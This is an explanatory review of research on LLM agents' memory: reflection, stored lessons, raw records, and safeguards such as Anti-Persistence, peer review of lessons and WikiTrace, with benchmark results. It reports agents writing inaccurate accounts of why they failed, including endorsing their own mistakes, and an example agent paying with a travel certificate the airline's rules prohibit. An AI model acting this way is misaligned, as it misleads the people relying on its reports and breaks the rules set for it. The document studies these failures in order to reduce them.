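Reflection helped most when the feedback identified the defect. After an audit rejected a model's method, the next attempt passed the audit in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without it. In most of the reflection retries that failed, the feedback showed only that the solution missed its target, not why. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly of this kind, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

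The reflecting models also received their previous program, which the others didn't, so the written reflection may account for only part of the gain. Even so, the results suggest that memory is most useful when it carries a specific piece of outside information from one trial to the next, though it can't make up for the lack of a good signal.

### Memory for single prompts

Memory could also help outside long tasks, because a model that answers thousands of similar questions could benefit from its old mistakes even if it answers each in one go. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) built a memory for this purpose in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*.

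They first had a model answer each practice question several times. For questions it always got wrong, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, compared a wrong answer with the known solution and wrote an analysis of the mistake, a corrected solution and a general principle of under 20 words. For the $12 tickets in the earlier example, an entry might include the wrong total of $41, a note that the model miscalculated the discount, the correct working, and the advice to calculate 25% as a quarter of the full price.

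At this stage, there is no answer key. The model answers a new question, and a search program retrieves the three most relevant entries. The model uses them to judge its answer, and a separate check flags answers the model seems uncertain about. If the answer fails either check, the model starts again from the question and the retrieved entries instead of editing its old answer.

GPT-3.5 averaged 69.9% across nine sets of questions with this method, compared with 61.2% when it answered once with a few worked examples in the prompt and 50.4% with three rounds of Self-Refine. On GSM-Hard, a more difficult version of the school math problems, the method corrected 38.6% of wrong answers and changed only 4.5% of right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, it raises a model's score if the initial accuracy is below a break-even point of about 90%. GPT-3.5 scored 41% with worked examples alone.

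GPT-3.5 scored 64.0% on GSM-Hard when it used entries found for each question and started its answer again. Its score fell to 54.6% with the same fixed examples for every question, and to 53.6% when it tried to repair its old answer instead of starting again.

Memory can help with single prompts. But the practice questions came with known answers and a better model wrote the corrections, so the model didn't necessarily learn all this from self-critique. As with DeepSeek's proof verifier, the outside feedback came in advance, though here it was kept in a searchable store instead of in the weights.

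The store also worked less well on questions other than the ones it was built from. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard with a store they had built from another model's mistakes on a different set of math problems. With an oracle choosing which answers to redo, GPT-3.5 scored 51.2%, compared with 68.6% using its own store.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested memory on both single-turn tasks and tasks that take many steps. The agents worked through a series of different tasks, learned after each one whether they had succeeded, and could use their stored memories in the next. The single-turn tasks included competition mathematics, science questions and choosing software tools. The tasks with many steps took place in simulated environments, including ALFWorld.

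The table compares the plain model with ReAct and ReMem. In ReAct, a standard agent design, the model writes its thoughts between actions but keeps nothing from earlier tasks. ReMem, the researchers' own method, can also reorganise its memory as it works. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Tasks | Plain model | ReAct | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single-turn | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
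| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many steps | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single-turn | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Many steps | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

ReMem improved on the plain model everywhere, but by much more on tasks with many steps. Memory doesn't explain all of that improvement. With Claude, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.78, and ReAct accounted for more than half of the gain. The remaining gain of 0.21 is about five times the gain on single-turn tasks, though some of it may come from the extra chances to think that ReMem gives the model.

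The difference may depend more on how similar the tasks are than on how many steps they take. Wei and colleagues found that memory helped more when the tasks in a set resembled one another, with correlations of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. Household tasks repeat the same few patterns, such as finding an object, heating or cooling it and putting it somewhere. Two mathematics competition problems may have almost nothing in common, so the solution to one helps little with the other.

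Whether to keep feedback after a task depends partly on whether similar tasks will follow. A help desk that answers fifty similar billing questions a day could benefit from a store of corrected answers, even though each reply is a single-turn task. An agent that moves a company's files to a new server must track hundreds of steps while it works, but it will have no use for the lessons afterwards if nobody asks for another move.

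## Should an agent store its own account of why it failed?

Suppose an airline's customer service agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the airline's rules prohibit, and the payment fails. The agent could write a lesson for next time, or the program could either keep only a record of the agent's actions and their results or delete everything.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a bad lesson. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so later agents will also try to pay with a certificate. A bare record would include the payment and the rejection, and a later agent might work out the real cause from them. If the program deletes everything, the next agent won't have the bad advice, but it may well make the same mistake.

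The main argument for storing lessons is that raw records are long and messy. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes raw records as a poor form of memory because they preserve the agent's false beliefs, faulty reasoning and failed attempts. A lesson can leave those out and fit in a sentence. But the agent often has little basis for writing one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a result of "success" or "failure" doesn't identify which of many actions was responsible, so the agent has to guess.

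### Why a false lesson can last

A false lesson can keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. In Du's example, an agent concludes that a software service always returns errors with a certain setting. If the agent avoids that setting from then on, it will never learn that the setting works.

An agent can correct a false recommendation more easily than a false warning. If it has stored the lesson that a setting works when it doesn't, the next call that uses the setting fails, and the agent has a reason to doubt the lesson. But lessons about failure are often warnings, and an agent that obeys a warning doesn't test it.

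Chance can also turn an accurate account of one failure into a bad rule. Suppose method A works on 80% of tasks and method B on 60%. The agent uses A until it fails once, then writes a lesson to avoid that method. The chance that A works ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agent has an 89% chance of abandoning the better method within ten tasks. An agent that counted outcomes could see that A usually works. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which examines whether chance results carry over into an agent's later decisions, cites several studies that observed or warned of luck and noise entering memory in this way.

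Du suggests giving lessons confidence scores, checking them against other memories and letting them expire. Once a lesson expired, the agent would try the service again, and it would fail again if the lesson was right.

### Lessons about the wrong task

Sometimes the agent gets the contrary evidence at the start of every trial, without having to look for it. Dixit and colleagues call it memory confabulation when an agent stores a false account and keeps acting on it anyway. They examined old Reflexion logs, which they attribute to GPT-3.5 Turbo, for 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent had up to 15 trials per task and needed at least one lesson on 50 of the tasks.

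To find memories that had stopped changing, they calculated a repetition rate for each task:

```
repetition rate = lessons that nearly copy an earlier one
                  / (number of lessons − 1)
```

The rate was at least one half on 16 of the 50 tasks. Those tasks took an average of 7.6 trials, compared with 1.5 for tasks where the lessons kept changing. None of the 121 lessons for the 16 tasks named the right object. When the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave.

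Hard tasks could cause both repeated lessons and slow progress, so Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again with no memory and a limit of ten trials. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight trials with lessons took one trial each without them, which suggests that the lessons had slowed the agent down. The agent didn't solve the other 14.

The researchers then had a program search the record for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating. The model had to explain those failures instead of identifying what had gone wrong on its own. The share of lessons that named the right object rose to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The new prompt also restated the task, which probably accounts for much of the improvement in naming the object. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had with no memory.

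GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its lessons under ordinary Reflexion, so mistaking the task may be mostly a weakness of older models. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks. On one task it had a new problem. It wrote planning advice instead of an action, and the simulation couldn't carry it out.

Dixit and colleagues' results are seriously inconsistent. They count none of the 16 tasks as solved within ten trials in the original logs, yet they list a solving time for every one, and 12 of those times are under ten. If the times are right, the agent with false lessons solved 12 tasks within the limit and the agent without memory solved two. The difference might come from a change in the model or the set-up, since the researchers didn't rerun ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is also odd that the agent eventually succeeded using only lessons about other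 objects, though a mismatch between lessons and tasks in the old logs could explain that. The two tasks that became easier without memory are therefore only weak evidence about how often lessons do harm.

The type of feedback may also matter. On WebShop, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, lessons stopped changing on 55 of 67 tasks. Over half of those repeated lessons described the symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but not which requirement the item had failed to meet. On the HumanEval programming problems, where a failed test gives the exact input and expected output, lessons stopped changing on only 4 of 23. When given the failed test and error type directly on those four problems, the agent solved one that it had previously failed but failed one that it had previously solved.

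### When an error returns through the record

Deleting a false lesson doesn't necessarily remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how the error can come back, a process it calls error reproduction. When an agent follows a false lesson, the record of that attempt includes the actions the lesson led to. A model that later draws new lessons from the record may infer the same false rule, even if the original lesson has been deleted.

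Their evidence that errors pass from one lesson to another is indirect. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents succeeded less often when retrieving it. In most of six comparisons, lessons based on attempts that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too. But agents may retrieve some lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if no errors had been passed on.

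Wang and colleagues designed Anti-Persistence to limit the problem. The program permanently stores each attempt's actions and outcome, but keeps any guidance a model writes from those records for only one task.

In their constructed example, the task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The program finds three failed attempts at similar tasks. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it, and in the third, it searched cupboards and drawers for a microwave instead of going straight to it. A model turns these failures into advice to hold the egg before heating it, heat it before putting it down, and go directly to the microwave. After the task, the program stores the new actions and the outcome and deletes the advice.

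Writing warnings from failures is one of four options. The program can also extract useful actions from successes, write a broader plan from successes, or give the agent the old records with no added guidance. It chooses by looking at up to ten similar past tasks:

```
reward = outcome − 0.05 × extra calls to write guidance
score  = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)
```

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. N is the number of similar past tasks found, and n is how many of those tasks the program used the option it is now scoring on. The average gives more weight to closer matches and recent tasks. The last term raises the score of rarely used options, so a few early failures don't permanently rule one out.

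The agents went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks without further updates to their memories. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of simple science experiments. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved. "Records" are past actions and outcomes, and "lessons" are stored rules and advice.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | Records | Lessons | Records and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
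|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
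| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Storing lessons was usually better than having no memory, which did worst on average. Records did better than lessons in seven of the nine rows. Anti-Persistence also came first in seven. With Gemma, it lost narrowly to Reflexion on ALFWorld and to records and lessons combined on ScienceWorld.

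Wang and colleagues also tested a version that kept its guidance for later tasks instead of deleting it. With Llama, this version's success rate was 26.7% on ALFWorld and 34.0% on WebShop, compared with 54.7% and 46.3% for the version that deleted its guidance. With Qwen, deleting the guidance raised the success rate by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. This is the most direct evidence for deleting the guidance, although much of the effect comes from Llama, a fairly weak model.

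The design is also sensitive to its settings. The researchers varied how many records the program retrieved, how many past outcomes it consulted and how quickly it discounted old outcomes. All eight alternatives did worse than the default. With Qwen on WebShop, they scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, compared with 50.7% for plain records. On ALFWorld, all eight still beat plain records.

Although Anti-Persistence writes new guidance for new tasks, it averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for plain records and 10.2 for lessons. This was partly because it sometimes used records directly and partly because some attempts were shorter. With Qwen and Gemma, however, it took more calls than plain records in five of six cases.

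Deleting guidance also removes good advice. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone and web apps, Qwen solved 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately false ones. The correct lessons helped much more than the false ones hurt, at least on first use. But when Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to select good lessons and added them permanently to Anti-Persistence, its WebShop score fell from 56% to 44%. For an agent that stored only lessons, the same selection raised the score from 38.7% to 46.0%.

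Anti-Persistence throws away the model's explanations but still needs reliable external feedback about which attempts succeeded. The program uses recorded outcomes to decide which attempts to imitate, which to treat as warnings and which of its four options to choose. In these benchmarks, the environment provides the outcomes. An agent that had to judge its own success could be too lenient and store failures as examples to follow.

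### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its lessons

A lesson can become less useful even when the experience behind it was good. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with ARC-AGI, puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions.

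When GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell from 100% to 52.6% over ten rounds. When it wrote lessons from all 19 solutions together, its accuracy stayed at 100%. Since the solutions were the same, the repeated updates must have caused the drop.

To find out which part of updating was harmful, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do on a larger stream of puzzles:

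| How the memory changes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old lessons | 43.2 |
| It adds lessons and can see the old ones, but can't change them | 50.0 |
| It adds and deletes lessons but can't rewrite them | 64.0 |
| It adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| The program keeps the raw records | 76.6 |

The model seems to have written worse lessons when it could see its old ones, perhaps because it built on earlier mistakes. Even lessons written without seeing old ones worked less well than raw records, so they had already lost some useful detail when first written. The model also grouped different kinds of problem together and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied.

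Stronger models had similar trouble when they could freely inspect, revise and delete their memories. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, reached 80% with it, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% with it, then fell to 48%, which was still above its no-memory score. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below its no-memory score.

Raw records work better than lessons in some tests but not in others. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini solved 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all its raw records, and between 58% and 85% with lessons, depending on the method. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with the best lesson method and at most 70% with any method based on records. Raw records also keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a long-running agent will eventually have to compress them. They recommend compressing them selectively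 and keeping the original evidence.

### Reviewing a lesson before storing it

Someone else can check an agent's lessons before it stores them. Zhu and colleagues call the travel certificate lesson a self-confirmation trap, because the agent makes a mistake during the task and then endorses it in the lesson it stores. The term doesn't cover an accurate note that the payment failed, or a mistake the agent first made while writing the lesson.

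In one method, two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, using the task's rules and the responses from its tools. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the program stores it only if both approve.

Human annotators checked lessons from a set of retail customer service tasks without knowing which method had produced them. When an agent wrote lessons from a single attempt of its own, 22% of the lessons endorsed an earlier mistake. The share was 11% when one model compared four of its own attempts, and 5% with the full method.

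The vote removes wrong lessons but also discards some correct ones. In one test, 80 of every 100 proposed lessons were correct. The two reviewers together kept about 66 of the correct lessons and two or three of the 20 wrong ones. Either reviewer alone would have kept 70 to 72 correct lessons and six to eight wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tested what false lessons do to later behaviour. They selected new tasks for which the agent had retrieved one and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions:

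| Treatment of the false lesson | Same error again (%) | Task solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50 | 40 |
| Removed | 30 | 55 |
| Corrected | 20 | 65 |

The agent still made the error in 30% of runs without the lesson, so the lesson wasn't the only cause. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it, probably because the agent then had a warning about a mistake it was prone to make. These were cases where the false lesson had already come up, so the figures don't show how much such lessons lower performance overall.

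Lessons from single attempts barely helped on new airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agent solved 76.4% of tasks with no memory, 76.5% with those lessons and 85.1% with lessons from the full method. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing several attempts, since adding the vote raised the score on repeated retail tasks only from 87.1% to 88.6%.

The full method used 1.85 times as many tokens to build its memory as writing lessons from one attempt. On later retail tasks, it used 21% fewer tokens than an agent with no memory, so it could save tokens overall if enough similar tasks follow. The reviewers can still make the same mistake, especially since both attempted the task and may still share a false belief. They also judge a lesson by reading the evidence, without testing the lesson.

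### Linking a lesson to its evidence

A system could also require the agent to give evidence for each lesson. Du describes a rule that would make an agent cite, say, three specific failures to call a service unreliable. This would discourage baseless claims and let a person check each claim later. The rule wouldn't catch a lesson based on unusual evidence, such as three failures during the same brief outage.

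Dixit and colleagues tried a simple version of this in their ALFWorld experiment. The agent had to quote the action that failed and the environment's response before explaining the cause and writing a new plan. It solved two of the 16 difficult tasks, the same number as with no memory.

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, lets an agent check the evidence behind a lesson when using it. Each lesson links to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record of that attempt. The agent reads all the lessons at the start of a task and is instructed to open the record if a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

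One false lesson was that an ALFWorld task involving a lamp is complete once the object is next to the lit lamp. The record behind it contradicts the lesson, so an agent that opened the record could discover the mistake. An agent with only the lesson failed a task that it could solve without memory.

DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 79.5 across eight sets of tasks with no memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to records. The links raised the cost per task by 17% compared with lessons alone. When the agent opened a record, it changed its plan 43% of the time, according to the language models that judged its reasoning.

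The links also reduced failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%. But when the agent was run again with no memory, it failed on 9.7% of those tasks, so some failures that seem to be caused by a bad lesson are probably due to chance.

To separate the causes, Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model linked 52% of the failures to something in memory. Wrong lessons accounted for 20% of all the failures. In most of the other memory-linked failures, the lesson was valid but the agent used it in the wrong situation or misunderstood it. Checking whether a lesson is true wouldn't prevent those failures. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly reports that many lessons helped on closely related tasks but did harm on others. Narrowing the conditions for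 using a lesson could often keep the benefit and reduce the harm.

In the WikiTrace tests on science experiments and Minecraft crafting tasks, lessons from failed attempts alone raised scores more than lessons from successful attempts alone, and using both worked best. Without access to the records, though, lessons from failures also caused the most new mistakes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose agents usually did worse with records and lessons together than with records alone. The difference may come from how the agents got their memories. In the Anti-Persistence experiments, all retrieved material had to fit within a fixed limit, so lessons may have taken space from useful records, while the WikiTrace agent could open a record when it needed one. Lee and colleagues also collected all their practice attempts without memory and never rewrote the lessons,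 so a false lesson couldn't influence the records or other lessons.

### What each safeguard costs and catches

The costs below have different baselines, so they don't show which method is cheapest overall.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | The agent may repeat old failures | Any false lesson | A mistake the agent tends to make anyway |
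| Extract failed actions by program | A separate program for each kind of environment | An account that ignores what visibly failed | A failure with no visible sign |
| Delete guidance after each task | New guidance for later tasks, and the loss of good lessons | A false rule that would otherwise return directly | The same false rule inferred again from the records |
| Have other models review lessons | 1.85 times the tokens to build the memory, and 18% of correct lessons | A lesson that contradicts the rules or the evidence | A belief that the reviewers share |
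| Link lessons to records | 17% more per task than lessons alone | A lesson that its own record contradicts | A misleading record, or one the agent doesn't open |

In the travel certificate example, a program that extracts failed actions would report the rejected payment, but the agent could still blame the order of its steps. If the program deleted the guidance after each task, a later model would have to explain the failure again. It might also blame the order, though that would be less plausible if several payments had been rejected with the steps in different orders. An agent that could open the original record would see the rejection for itself, and a reviewer with the airline's rules could identify the real cause.

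If the payment system had accepted the certificate by mistake, the record would contain a successful payment and no failed action to extract. An agent that opened the record would then find support for the bad advice. If the program also counted the task as a success, Anti-Persistence could use it as an example to follow. Zhu and colleagues warn that an action isn't necessarily allowed just because a tool accepted it. A reviewer would have to compare the payment with the airline's rules to catch this error.
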